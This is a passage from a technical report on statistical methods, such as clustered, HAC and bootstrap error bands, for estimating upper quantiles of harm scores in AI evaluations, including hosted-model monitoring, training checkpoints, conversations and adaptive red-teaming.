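Janson and Rajaratnam designed the model in *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions* for a single series of yearly temperatures. It assumes that observations have a meaningful order, are evenly spaced and don't form clusters, and that the series behaves the same way throughout. It also assumes that a fixed fraction of each error carries over to the next and that the innovations are i.i.d. Most AI evaluations break at least one of these assumptions. The best match is *adaptive red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and choose each prompt in response to the last result.

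A search of research preprints in 2026 found no use of quantile regression with autoregressive errors on AI evaluation data, though it may have missed some. The closest results were papers on the method itself, such as those by Yüzbaşı and colleagues and by Jurečková and colleagues, who illustrate their estimator with real-estate prices.

| Kind of evaluation | How the correlation behaves | Suitable treatment |
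|---|---|---|
| Several answers to one prompt | Equal for all pairs of answers | Treat each prompt as a cluster |
| Regular checks of a hosted model | Returns daily and weekly, or shifts with an update | Add terms for time of day, day of week and known updates |
| Turns in a conversation | Fades, but not to zero | Treat each conversation as a cluster, with carry-over inside it |
| Successive training checkpoints | Looks very persistent because of the trend | Add the training step as a covariate, and repeat the training |
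| An agent that keeps memory | May last until the memory changes | Run many sessions from the same starting memory |
| Adaptive red-teaming in one session | Fades, but also affects which prompts come next | Model the carry-over, and simulate the choice of prompts |

### Order and even spacing

An autoregressive model needs observations with a natural order, which evaluation results may lack. Evaluators often send many prompts at once, so the order of the rows in a results file may reflect only how somebody numbered the questions. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014) notes that observations in a cluster typically have no natural order unless they follow one another in time.

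Regular checks of a hosted model (a model that a provider runs on its own servers) do have an order. But in the GPT-4o study by Tschisgale and Wulff, ten answers arrived every three hours. If all the answers were put in one list, nine out of ten neighbouring pairs would be simultaneous and the tenth would be three hours apart, yet an autoregressive model would treat every pair as one step apart. Averaging each batch solves this, but the quantiles then describe batch averages instead of single answers.

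Technical difficulties also left nine time points without data. If the errors followed an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5, the errors of the two checks on either side of this gap would have a correlation of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. An evaluator who closed the gap would treat that correlation as 0.5. Tschisgale and Wulff filled the gap with the overall mean, which makes little difference in a series of 702 time points. With many gaps, it would be better to restart the autoregression after each one.

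### Clusters: ten answers to one prompt

Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Each answer has a latent score, which is its underlying severity before a judge assigns it a grade. The scores are Gaussian, and those of any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times. The correlation between two attempts at the same question was 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. These figures are for right-or-wrong outcomes. A latent Gaussian correlation of 0.5 would give such outcomes a correlation of at most 0.33, so most of these results point to latent correlations above 0.5.

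At τ = 0.95, a latent correlation of 0.5 gives the exceedance indicators a correlation of 0.20. The next table compares this cluster with an AR(1) pattern that has the same correlation between neighbours and restarts with each prompt.

| Distance between two answers to one prompt | Exceedance correlation, cluster | Exceedance correlation, AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.077 |
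| 3 | 0.204 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.204 | Less than 0.001 |

In the cluster, each answer is equally correlated with the nine others, so the variance of the estimated quantile grows by a factor of

1 + 9 × 0.204 = 2.84.

For the AR(1) pattern, ten answers contain nine pairs at distance 1, eight at distance 2 and so on. With r_k as the exceedance correlation at distance k, the factor is

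1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/10) r_k = 1.57, with k running from 1 to 9.

The 1,000 answers are worth about 350 independent ones if the prompts form clusters, but about 640 under the AR(1) pattern. An evaluator who used the AR(1) standard error on clustered answers would report a standard error of 0.084 standard deviations of the score instead of 0.113, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true quantile only about 85% of the time. The gap widens as clusters grow, and with 100 answers per prompt, the effective number of answers falls by a factor of 21 under clustering and 1.67 under AR(1).

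The correlation between answers in a cluster doesn't fade with distance, because all ten answers share whatever makes the prompt dangerous. The tenth is as correlated with the first as with the ninth. Suppose the first nine answers to a prompt all score 2 standard deviations above the average. An AR(1) model uses only the ninth and predicts that the tenth will be 1.0 above the average. The correct prediction uses all nine and is 1.8.

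The order of answers within a cluster is arbitrary, so shuffling them leaves the true correlations unchanged. If the answers instead followed an AR(1) pattern, shuffling them within each prompt would reduce the average correlation between neighbouring scores from 0.5 to 0.18. An autoregressive fit uses the order of the answers, so its estimates for clustered answers would change somewhat with every shuffle, even though the data contain the same information.

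Some researchers already treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies how narrow training on bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly, and bases its statistical tests on prompts because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts, but they also give a standard error that treats all attempts as independent. With 50 questions, 64 attempts at each, and a correlation of 0.6 between attempts at the same question, that standard error would be about six times too small for generalizing to similar questions.

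### Stationarity: cycles and updates in hosted models

Suppose a 24-hour cycle accounts for 20% of the variance in a hosted model's scores, and the rest is independent noise. Tschisgale and Wulff attributed a similar share of variance to all their cycles combined. If checks run every three hours, the correlation between two checks' scores depends on the time between them, as follows.

| Time between checks | True correlation | AR(1) fitted to neighbouring checks |
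|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 6 hours | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 12 hours | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 24 hours | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A daily cycle makes the correlation between checks return every 24 hours, which an AR(1) model can't reproduce because its correlation only fades with time. After a bad check at 3 p.m., the AR(1) term adjusts the next prediction but not the one for 3 p.m. tomorrow. It also gives the wrong error bar for the mean score. If the checks cover whole days evenly, the cycle cancels out of the mean, and the variance of the mean is 0.8 times what the i.i.d. formula gives. The AR(1) correction would instead give 1.33 times the i.i.d. value.

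Time-of-day terms describe the cycle directly. Daily and weekly cycles each need a sine and a cosine covariate, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance when they peak. The daily pattern in Tschisgale and Wulff's data also differed between days of the week, so separate daily and weekly terms would not be enough. Describing all six of their periods takes 12 coefficients, while only about 35 of their 693 observed batches would exceed the 0.95 quantile. Estimating a separate level for each of the 56 three-hour slots in a week would leave fewer than one exceedance per slot on average.

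An evaluator who only wants the marginal quantile over all hours can leave these terms out and instead spread measurements evenly over at least one full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend. But omitting a disturbance from the regression can distort the slopes as well as the error bars. According to *Cross-Sectional Error Dependence in Panel Quantile Regressions*, this can happen in quantile regression even where least squares would give correct slopes, and clustered standard errors don't fix it. For example, if busy hours make scores on long tasks more erratic but don't affect short tasks, the estimated effect of task length on the 0.95 quantile will include the effect of busy hours. That estimate is correct for risk averaged over the day, but not for a comparison at a fixed hour.

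Model updates also break stationarity. *GardenBench* (2026) tests models every day, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on July 27 than on July 26. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because other models' scores also varied from day to day.

Anthropic gives a clearer case from April 2026. On April 16 it added a prompt instruction that made its models less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction harmed coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Several changes, including this one, affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so users saw what looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. In an earlier episode, three infrastructure bugs intermittently reduced the quality of Claude's answers (InfoQ,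 2025). Heavy demand caused none of the bugs, so time-of-day terms might not have captured their effects.

A temporary drop of this kind can look like carry-over. If an evaluator checks a model hourly for 30 days and its scores fall by one standard deviation for four of those days, consecutive checks will have a correlation of about 0.10 even if the noise is independent. Checks twelve hours apart will still have a correlation of 0.09, whereas an AR(1) model with φ = 0.10 would give almost zero. The better remedy is a covariate that equals 1 while the change is in effect, or a separate analysis of each version.

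The provider can also affect a run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that services offering the same open model differed in how much text they accepted, how reliably they followed the technical protocol and how fast they ran. It did not compare the quality of answers, but a smaller text limit can make a long task impossible. An evaluator should stay with one provider or record which one handled each run.

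### Stationarity: trends across training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and may test each of these *checkpoints*. If the scores rise as training continues, high scores follow high scores, and the series looks strongly autocorrelated even if the errors are independent.

Suppose a score rises by 2 points per checkpoint and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator who fits an autoregression without a trend will estimate φ at about 0.83 with 20 checkpoints and 0.99 with 100. The estimate is worse for the longer series because the trend accounts for more of its variance. Adding the training step as a covariate reduces the estimate to roughly zero. The evaluator may need to fit a curve instead of a straight line, since any part of the trend that the fit misses will also look like carry-over.

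Janson and Rajaratnam found that an autoregressive model with no proxies fitted the thermometer record fairly well but had little power to estimate temperatures in earlier centuries. Their procedure for choosing the number of components tended to favour very few, so they required at least three.

Errors probably carry over between checkpoints, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights and may inherit its peculiarities. With only one training run, it is hard to distinguish this carry-over from a trend. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps, because a real trend should appear in every repetition. Evaluators usually test all checkpoints on the same prompts, so the results are also clustered by prompt.

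Series of evaluation runs are often very short. Nadaf measured models' preference for misaligned answers at six checkpoints during training. Six checkpoints give only five pairs of consecutive scores for estimating φ, and even 20 would give only one score above the 0.95 quantile. It makes more sense to estimate a tail quantile over many prompts at each checkpoint and then compare it across checkpoints.

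### Linear carry-over and i.i.d. innovations: conversations and memory

Turns in a conversation have a real order, and earlier turns affect later ones, but conversations also differ in topic and user. Schessl calculated correlations within each conversation, which removes these differences, and acknowledges that the resulting correction assumes a stationary AR(1) process. Suppose that differences between conversations account for 30% of the variance in scores, and the rest follows an AR(1) model with φ = 0.5. When all conversations are pooled, the correlation is 0.65 between neighbouring turns and 0.48 two turns apart, but it levels off at 0.30, whereas an AR(1) model with φ = 0.65 would give 0.01 ten turns apart. Schessl's second correction, which resamples whole conversations, allows for both the dependence between turns and the differences between conversations.

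The carry-over may also be nonlinear. In a hypothetical chatbot, refusals score about 10 for harm and harmful replies about 70. The chance of a harmful reply is 2% after a refusal but 80% after a harmful reply, perhaps because the user builds on what the chatbot has already revealed. In the long run, 9% of replies are harmful.

The correlation between replies k turns apart is 0.78^k, exactly as in an AR(1) series with φ = 0.78. Yet the next-run 0.95 quantile is about 10 after a refusal and about 70 after a harmful reply. The whole 60-point difference carries over, which would require φ = 1, and an AR(1) series with φ = 1 isn't stationary. The innovations aren't i.i.d. either. After a refusal they are mostly near zero with rare jumps upwards, while after a harmful reply one in five is a large drop. A plot of the score correlations would miss these violations, but comparing the harm rates after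 each kind of reply would reveal them, and the evaluator could then use the kind of reply as a covariate.

Shocks in a stationary AR(1) series fade, but an agent's memory can make the effects of one run last. If an agent saves a mistaken note in its tenth task, the note may affect every later task until somebody deletes it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent which retains information is no longer the same test object a week later, even if nobody has announced a change. If so, a longer series doesn't give a more precise estimate of one fixed quantile, because the quantile moves.

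An evaluator can instead save a copy of the agent's memory and start many sessions from it. Each session is then a cluster, and comparing behaviour on the first task across all sessions with behaviour on the tenth shows how it changes as memory builds up. The results apply only to agents that start with a similar memory.

Schessl recommends analysing the differences between successive values, which reduced the correlation from 0.93 to 0.12 for the most strongly correlated running total. But a quantile of these differences would measure how suddenly harm rises rather than how high it gets.

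### Adaptive red-teaming

A red team may move to a stronger attack after a near miss, or drop an approach that has failed. Adapting to earlier results in this way biases ordinary quantile regression if errors carry over from one run to the next. In the earlier example of a team that raised the token budget after high scores, the budget appeared to raise the 0.95 quantile by 0.82 standard deviations, although it had no effect.

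A correctly specified autoregressive model avoids this bias. The team chooses the next prompt before the next innovation occurs, so the choice can depend on all earlier errors but not on that innovation. The innovation therefore has a τ-quantile of zero whatever prompt the team picks, which is enough to identify β. In the example, the last error accounts for the higher scores, and the estimated budget effect is about zero. With 1,000 runs and QUARTS, the standard error is about 0.20 standard deviations of the score.

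The bootstrap that Janson and Rajaratnam propose doesn't give this standard error. It simulates new errors but keeps the covariates fixed. That suits tree rings, because simulated temperature errors shouldn't alter them, but in red-teaming, different errors would have led to different prompts. Because the bootstrap keeps the budgets fixed, its simulated errors are unrelated to the budget that follows, so the two effects look easier to separate than they were. The bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.14, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 84% of the time.

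The remedy is to simulate the team's decisions as well. After each simulated score, the program applies the team's rule to choose the next prompt and then generates the next score. This is easy if software chose the prompts, but human red-teamers may not be able to state the rule they followed.

Some rules make the effects impossible to separate. Suppose x_t = c × y_(t−1), so that the strength of each attack is exactly proportional to the last score. Leaving out the intercept, the model becomes

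y_t = (φ + cβ)y_(t−1) − φcβy_(t−2) + ε_t.

Swapping φ and cβ leaves this equation unchanged, so no number of runs can show whether φ is 0.5 and cβ is 0.2 or the other way round. Choosing some of the prompts at random solves the problem.

The argument for the autoregressive model also requires errors to carry over from one run to later runs. If the team resets the system before each prompt and the covariates describe the prompts well, the errors may be independent, in which case ordinary quantile regression is unbiased even though the team reacts to results. If errors persist only because each new prompt is a variation on an earlier one, they carry over from the earlier prompt to its variation. An automated attack that keeps returning to its best prompt so far produces a branching tree of prompts, so the model may need the error from the parent prompt's run instead of the previous run's error.

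### Diagnostics

An evaluator can check the assumptions in four steps:

1. Plot the scores against time, turn number or training step, and add covariates for any trend, cycle or known update.
2. Fit ordinary quantile regression, mark the exceedances, and calculate their correlation at each distance.
3. Shuffle the runs within each cluster and repeat the calculation.
4. Fit the autoregressive model and check whether its innovations and exceedances are still correlated.

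*The Cross-Quantilogram* (Han, Linton and colleagues, 2014) studies the correlation in the second step, known as the *quantilogram*. Let h_t be the exceedance indicator of run t minus (1 − τ). The correlation at distance k is the average of h_t × h_(t−k), divided by τ(1 − τ). It works for heavy-tailed scores because it depends only on which runs exceed the quantile. The correlation fades quickly under AR(1) errors, stays level within a cluster, and returns every 24 hours if there is a daily cycle. For a hosted model, the calculation should therefore extend to distances of at least a week. The method also requires a stationary series, which is why the plot comes first. The paper recommends a bootstrap for the error bars, since the usual limits for a correlation don't hold in general.

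One shuffle gives a noisy result, but the average over many shuffles is the same as the average over all pairs of runs in a cluster. The example with ten answers to each of 100 prompts has 4,500 such pairs.

| Pattern | Exceedance correlation, original neighbours | After shuffling | Expected pairs in which both answers exceed the 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| AR(1) within each prompt | 0.20 | 0.06 | 25 |
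| Cluster | 0.20 | 0.20 | 55 |

*Quantile regression with clustered data* (Parente and Santos Silva, 2013) gives a formal test for correlation within clusters. In its simplest form, for clusters of equal size, the test statistic is the average exceedance correlation over all pairs in the same cluster, multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. Without correlation, it approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The statistic would be about 13.7 for the cluster in the example and 4.2 for the AR(1) pattern, so the test would normally detect both but not tell them apart. In the paper's simulations with 100 clusters of five, the test detected a correlation of one third between errors more than 99% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was close to 5%. The simulations covered only quantiles from 0.25 to 0.75, and the test may be less reliable at 0.95, where exceedances are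 few.

The last check can show that an evaluator has mistaken a cluster for carry-over. An AR(1) model fitted to the clustered answers gives φ = 0.5, but its innovations have a correlation of −0.17 at distance 1 and +0.17 at every longer distance within a prompt. With 100 prompts, these correlations are easy to detect. The correlations between exceedances of the fitted next-run quantile are much smaller, about −0.03 and +0.05, and could easily be missed at any single distance. The evaluator should therefore check both the innovations and the exceedances, including at distances beyond the first.

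## How can error bands allow for dependence without an autoregressive model?

When runs fit no autoregressive pattern, an evaluator can keep the ordinary quantile regression estimate and correct only its error band, because the estimate still approaches the marginal quantile under weak dependence. The estimate's covariance matrix is D⁻¹ΛD⁻¹/n, where only Λ, the long-run variance of the exceedance terms z_t, depends on how the runs are related. The evaluator can either estimate Λ or resample instead. Neither approach removes the bias that arises when testers choose conditions in response to earlier, correlated results.

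### Weighting covariances by distance

Λ adds up covariances at every distance, but a finite series can't provide reliable estimates of all of them. Giving each estimated covariance full weight would be useless, because the fit makes the terms z_t average about zero, and the whole sum would then be about zero too. HAC estimators instead give less weight to pairs of runs that are further apart. Galvao and Yoon developed one for quantile regression, modelled on the Newey–West standard errors that economists use for averages. Chen and colleagues write it as

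Λ̂ = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_s K((t − s)/M) ẑ_t ẑ_s′

where ẑ_t is z_t calculated from the fitted quantile. With the common Bartlett weights, K falls in a straight line from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance M. If M is 5, neighbouring runs get a weight of 0.8, runs two apart get 0.6, and runs five or more apart get none.

In the earlier example of 1,000 Gaussian AR(1) scores with φ = 0.5, dependence multiplies the variance of the estimated 0.95 quantile by 1.69. The average HAC estimate of this factor depends on M.

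| M | Average estimate of the variance factor (true value 1.69) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 1.51 |
| 200 | 1.37 |

A small M makes the variance estimate too low because it leaves out real covariances. A large M also makes it too low, because the fitted quantile always has 50 runs above it, even in a sample with unusually many high scores. The estimate also gets noisier as M grows, and its random error rises from roughly 16% of the true variance at M = 20 to roughly 43% at M = 200.

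Chen and colleagues choose M with an automatic rule that approximates the exceedance terms by a first-order autoregression. In this example it would pick about 20. But the rule can fail when the dependence has another form. In the earlier example of steady and erratic stretches of 50 runs, neighbouring exceedances have a correlation of only 0.05, but it persists for dozens of runs. The rule would choose an M of about 4, which would make the standard error 57% of its correct size. An evaluator should therefore check the correlations between exceedances many runs apart before accepting an automatic choice.

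HAC estimators also require a stationary series and covariates that aren't too persistent. According to *Inference in Predictive Quantile Regressions*, a HAC t-statistic doesn't follow its usual distribution when a covariate behaves almost like a random walk and its changes are correlated with the errors. A token budget that a team raises or lowers slightly after each score could behave this way.

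### Resampling stretches of runs

The block bootstrap gets an error band without a formula for Λ:

1. Choose a block length, such as 20 runs.
2. Draw blocks of that length at random from the series, with replacement, until there are as many runs as before. Blocks can start anywhere and overlap, and each run keeps its test conditions.
3. Join the blocks and refit the quantile regression.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and use the spread of the estimates as the band.

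Refitting also accounts for the density near the quantile, which the HAC approach has to estimate separately. The method is weakest at the joins between blocks, where unrelated runs become neighbours. With blocks of length l, two runs k apart stay in the same block in a share 1 − k/l of cases. This share is the Bartlett weight with M = l, so blocks that are too short understate the variance, as a small M does.

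*Normal Limits, Nonnormal Limits, and the Bootstrap for Quantiles of Dependent Data* (2012) proves that the block bootstrap works for a single quantile without covariates if the blocks get longer as the series grows but each makes up a shrinking share of it. The distribution must also be smooth at the quantile. Judge scores with only a few grades violate this condition, so the block bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of ties.

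Gregory, Lahiri and Nordman proposed a refined block bootstrap for quantile regression in 2018. *Consistent Specification Test of the Quantile Autoregression* (2020) describes their method as smoothing the observations and tapering the blocks, so that runs near the joins between blocks get less weight. Gregory and colleagues also proved that the plain block bootstrap works under weaker conditions than earlier theory required. Chen and colleagues left the refined version out of their simulations because earlier comparisons suggested that its error rates were close to those of HAC estimators.

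Blocks drawn from anywhere in the series also mix early and late runs, which is wrong if the dependence changes over time. *Inference for non-stationary time series quantile regression with inequality constraints* (2024) proposes a *multiplier bootstrap* for this case. The method adds up the exceedance terms within each block, multiplies each block's total by a fresh Gaussian random number, and uses the resulting sums to calculate how much the estimate could vary. The runs stay in place, so the variance can differ between parts of the series.

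### Allowing for error in the variance estimate

The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, as if the standard error were exact. *Fixed-smoothing* methods use a larger critical value than 1.96 to allow for the error in Λ̂. Hwang and Valdés (2024), in *Fixed-smoothing Asymptotic Theory and HAR Inference for Quantile Regression*, treat M as a fixed share of the number of runs. Λ̂ then remains a random multiple of the true Λ however long the series becomes. The distribution of this multiple doesn't depend on anything unknown, so we can simulate the right critical value. With Bartlett weights and M = 0.2n, the critical value is about 2.57. Using 1.96 with the same M would give intervals that contain the true value only about 88% of the time, even with very long series.

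Another estimator multiplies the exceedance terms by K slow cosine waves, each of which gives a rough estimate of Λ, and averages the K estimates. The critical value comes from a t distribution with K degrees of freedom, so it is 2.57 for K = 5 and 2.09 for K = 20. More waves give a narrower interval, but the faster ones miss long-lasting dependence.

*Self-normalisation* avoids estimating either Λ or the density. The evaluator estimates the quantile from the first run, the first two runs and so on, and measures how much these estimates move. If θ̂_k is the estimate from the first k runs, the measure is

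V_n = √[(1/n²) Σ k²(θ̂_k − θ̂_n)²], with k running from 1 to n.

The 95% interval is θ̂_n ± 6.74V_n/√n. The multiplier 6.74 is large because V_n is typically much smaller than the standard deviation it replaces. More dependence increases V_n and the error in θ̂_n in the same proportion, so the unknown scale cancels in their ratio. However, the median interval is about 19% wider than it would be if the long-run variance were known.

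Hoga and Schulz (2025), in *Self-Normalized Inference in (Quantile, Expected Shortfall) Regressions for Time Series*, extend this idea to regression coefficients. They report that methods based on a bootstrap or a direct estimate of the long-run variance have seriously distorted error rates when the errors are strongly dependent. Self-normalisation also has a problem in the tail, because it uses estimates from the start of the series, and the 0.95 quantile of the first ten runs is just their highest score. The factor k² limits the influence of these early estimates, but their influence can be ignored only when the series has many exceedances.

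### Reading several quantiles together

All the intervals so far apply to one quantile at a time. If an evaluator reports correct 95% intervals for the 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles of independent scores, the chance that at least one misses its true value is about 14%.

In a study of 1,188 months of US share returns, Chen and colleagues show how this can mislead. The estimated effect of market volatility is 4.91 at τ = 0.91, with an interval from 0.83 to 8.98, and 5.26 at τ = 0.93, with an interval from −0.81 to 11.34. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two effects, with a test statistic of 0.36 and a critical value of 2.77. But somebody who read the intervals separately might conclude that the effect exists at the first level and disappears just above it.

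Their *uniform band* has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every level in a chosen range at once. The method works as follows:

1. Fit quantile regressions at a grid of levels and calculate a standard error for each coefficient.
2. Use a HAC estimator to find the long-run covariances of the exceedance terms, both within each level and between levels.
3. Simulate random paths with these covariances. For each simulation, calculate the t-statistic at every level, including the error that comes from estimating its variance.
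4. Record the largest absolute t-statistic in each simulation, and take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the critical value.
5. Extend the band by that many standard errors on either side of the estimate at every level.

The second step is necessary because estimates at nearby levels tend to err in the same direction, so a correction that treated them as unrelated would make the band too wide. The conditions are the same as for a single quantile, except that the density must be smooth and positive over the whole range.

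For the two levels in the share example, the joint critical value is 2.80. The larger t-statistic is 3.07, so the effect is significant at one or both levels. For the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95, the critical value rises to 3.72. The band at τ = 0.91 would then run from about −1.0 to 10.9 and include zero, although the effect remains clearly significant at other quantiles. An evaluator should therefore choose the range of quantiles before seeing the results. An evaluator who only cares about the upper tail can leave out the other quantiles and get a narrower band.

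Chen and colleagues also simulated how often their methods reject a true slope at the 5% level. The covariate and the errors both followed AR(1) models with the same φ. The last column is for a uniform band over 17 quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Observations | φ | HAC, τ = 0.9 | Fixed-smoothing, τ = 0.5 | Fixed-smoothing, τ = 0.9 | Uniform band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 9.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 9.8% |
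| 200 | 0.5 | 11.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 18.7% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| 500 | 0 | 6.2% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 12.2% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| 800 | 0 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 800 | 0.5 | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 800 | 0.8 | 10.8% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% |

Fixed-smoothing helps most when dependence is strong, but it doesn't fully correct the error rate at τ = 0.9. With 200 observations, the rate is 9.0% even when they are independent, so dependence can't be the whole explanation. Only about 20 of those observations exceed the 0.9 quantile. The uniform band has similar problems. With 800 observations and φ = 0.8, a nominal 95% band contains the true slope at all 17 levels about 91% of the time. These figures use the automatic choice of M, and Chen and colleagues found that the uniform band's error rate was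 closer to 5% with larger values of M.

The simulations stop at τ = 0.9, where the 800 observations give about 80 exceedances. An evaluator would need 1,600 runs to get as many at τ = 0.95 and 8,000 at τ = 0.99.

### Runs that share a prompt

For clusters, the evaluator gives every pair of runs in the same cluster full weight and ignores pairs from different clusters. If S_g is the sum of the exceedance terms in cluster g, the estimate is

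Λ̂ = (1/n) Σ_g S_g S_g′.

This works whether the correlation inside a cluster fades or stays level, so it suits both repeated answers to one prompt and turns of one conversation. Yoon and Galvao developed a clustered estimator of this kind for repeated outcomes of the same individuals. It mainly requires that clusters be independent. If all prompts on one topic share the same weakness, each topic has to be treated as one cluster.

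The formula can also make a band narrower. Suppose an evaluator compares the 0.95 quantiles of ordinary and adversarial prompts, using ten runs for each of 100 prompts and the earlier exceedance correlation of 0.20. If each prompt belongs to only one type, the standard error of the difference is 0.226 standard deviations of the score. If the evaluator instead writes an ordinary and an adversarial version of every prompt and runs each version five times, the standard error falls to 0.120. The difficulty that the two versions share cancels out of the difference, provided the adversarial wording shifts all scores equally.

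Resampling whole clusters and refitting the regression each time gives an error band without a density estimate. *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* offers a faster method, the *wild gradient bootstrap*, which multiplies each cluster's exceedance total by a random weight instead of refitting. In simulations, this method performed well with few clusters, strong correlation within clusters and unequal cluster sizes.

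### A separate level for each prompt

An evaluator who wants to know how a token budget affects scores on the same prompt might give each prompt its own intercept. This is *fixed-effects quantile regression*, and its estimates can be biased because each intercept relies on only a few runs. *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* (Chiang and Wu, 2026) shows that the bias in the slope is about B/T, where T is the number of runs per prompt and B doesn't depend on T. With many prompts, the random error can be smaller than this bias, so even a correct standard error gives a misleading interval.

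Their remedy is a *split-panel jackknife*. The evaluator fits the model to all the runs, then separately to the first half and the second half of each prompt's runs. Each half has a bias of about 2B/T. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-estimates therefore cancels the bias:

2(β + B/T) − (β + 2B/T) = β.

When runs are correlated, each half has to be a contiguous block. If the series were split into odd- and even-numbered runs, the runs in each half would be further apart than in the full series, so their dependence would be different and the bias wouldn't simply double. The standard errors are clustered by prompt.

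Chiang and Wu tested this at τ = 0.9 with ten times as many individuals as periods. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true slope. The intervals in the two dependent designs used clustered standard errors.

| Simulated data | Without bias correction | With contiguous jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| Independent over time | 77–80% | 89–93% |
| First dependent design | 47% | 87.5% |
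| Second dependent design | 10% | 85% |

For correlated runs, the theory requires independent individuals, stationary series whose dependence fades, and a number of individuals that doesn't grow faster than the number of periods. It also excludes the previous score as a covariate. *GMM for Panel Data Quantile Regression* (Galvao, Hounyo and Lin, 2026) allows previous scores and covariates that are correlated with the errors, but its theory needs far more periods than individuals.

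This approach wouldn't suit 100 prompts with ten runs each. At τ = 0.95, each prompt would average half an exceedance, and its sample quantile would be its highest score. The slope would also describe the tail of scores within a prompt, whereas a release decision usually requires the tail over all prompts.

### Bands that remain valid after early stopping

Evaluators may stop testing once a result looks clear, but ordinary intervals are designed for a number of runs fixed beforehand. If somebody checks a 95% interval after every 200 runs up to 1,000, it has about a 14% chance of excluding the true value at least once.

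In November 2026, Kutta and Shao, in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, published a method that permits any stopping rule after an initial *burn-in* of m runs. From then on, the interval after n runs is

θ̂_n ± q × w(n/m) × V_n/√n.

V_n is the same measure as before, updated after each run. The evaluator chooses the slowly growing function w in advance, and simulation gives the constant q. Together they make the interval wide enough that, with a probability of about 95%, it contains the true quantile at every n from m onwards. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the interval lies below a harm limit, or continue and try to show that the quantile is below a stricter limit. A second version also uses estimates from separate blocks of the series and typically gives narrower intervals.

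The method requires a stationary series with weak dependence. The 95% guarantee holds only in the limit as the burn-in length m grows, so the evaluator can't stop before run m or choose a very small m. With m = 200, only about ten runs would exceed the 0.95 quantile by the time the first interval appeared.

### A worked example with 100 prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 independently chosen prompts ten times under the same conditions and gives each output a finely graded harm score from 0 to 100. The evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance and wants to estimate the marginal 0.95 quantile of the scores over similar prompts.

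1. Sort all 1,000 scores and take the 950th, which is 62. Exactly 50 runs score higher.
2. Count the exceedances for each prompt:

| Exceedances out of ten runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 75 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

3. Subtract the expected count of 0.5 from each prompt's count, square the result, and add up the squares. The total is 137, so Λ̂ = 137/1,000 = 0.137. Independent runs would give 0.0475, so clustering multiplies the variance by 2.9.
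4. Estimate the density near the quantile. If 52 runs score within 5 points of 62, the density is 52/(1,000 × 10) = 0.0052 per point. *Stationary Errors and Quantile Regression in Short Panels* (2026) uses the same combination of cluster totals and a density estimate from errors near zero.
5. Calculate the standard error, √(0.137/1,000)/0.0052 = 2.25 points. Multiplying by √(100/99), a small correction for the number of clusters, gives 2.26.
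6. Multiply by 1.98, the critical value of a t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. The 95% band is 62 ± 4.5, or 57.5 to 66.5.
7. As a check, draw 100 prompts with replacement, keep all ten runs of each, and recalculate the quantile. Repeat this 2,000 times and compare the middle 95% of the results with the band.

If the evaluator had treated the runs as independent, the band would have been 59.4 to 64.6. The bootstrap band may be lopsided, because scores usually become sparser above the quantile. If it differs greatly from the band that relies on a density estimate and a Gaussian approximation, the estimate or the approximation is probably poor.

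Even with a hundred clusters, the variance estimate can be imprecise. Two prompts, one with six exceedances and the other with seven, account for 72.5 of the total of 137, so more than half of the estimated variance comes from 2% of the prompts. The random error in that estimate is about 39%, the same as for 13 clusters with Gaussian totals. Using 13 degrees of freedom would widen the band to 62 ± 4.9.

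Fewer prompts would make this much worse. With ten prompts and 100 runs each, the standard error would be about 6 points if the exceedance correlation stayed at 0.20, and one dangerous prompt could determine most of the result.

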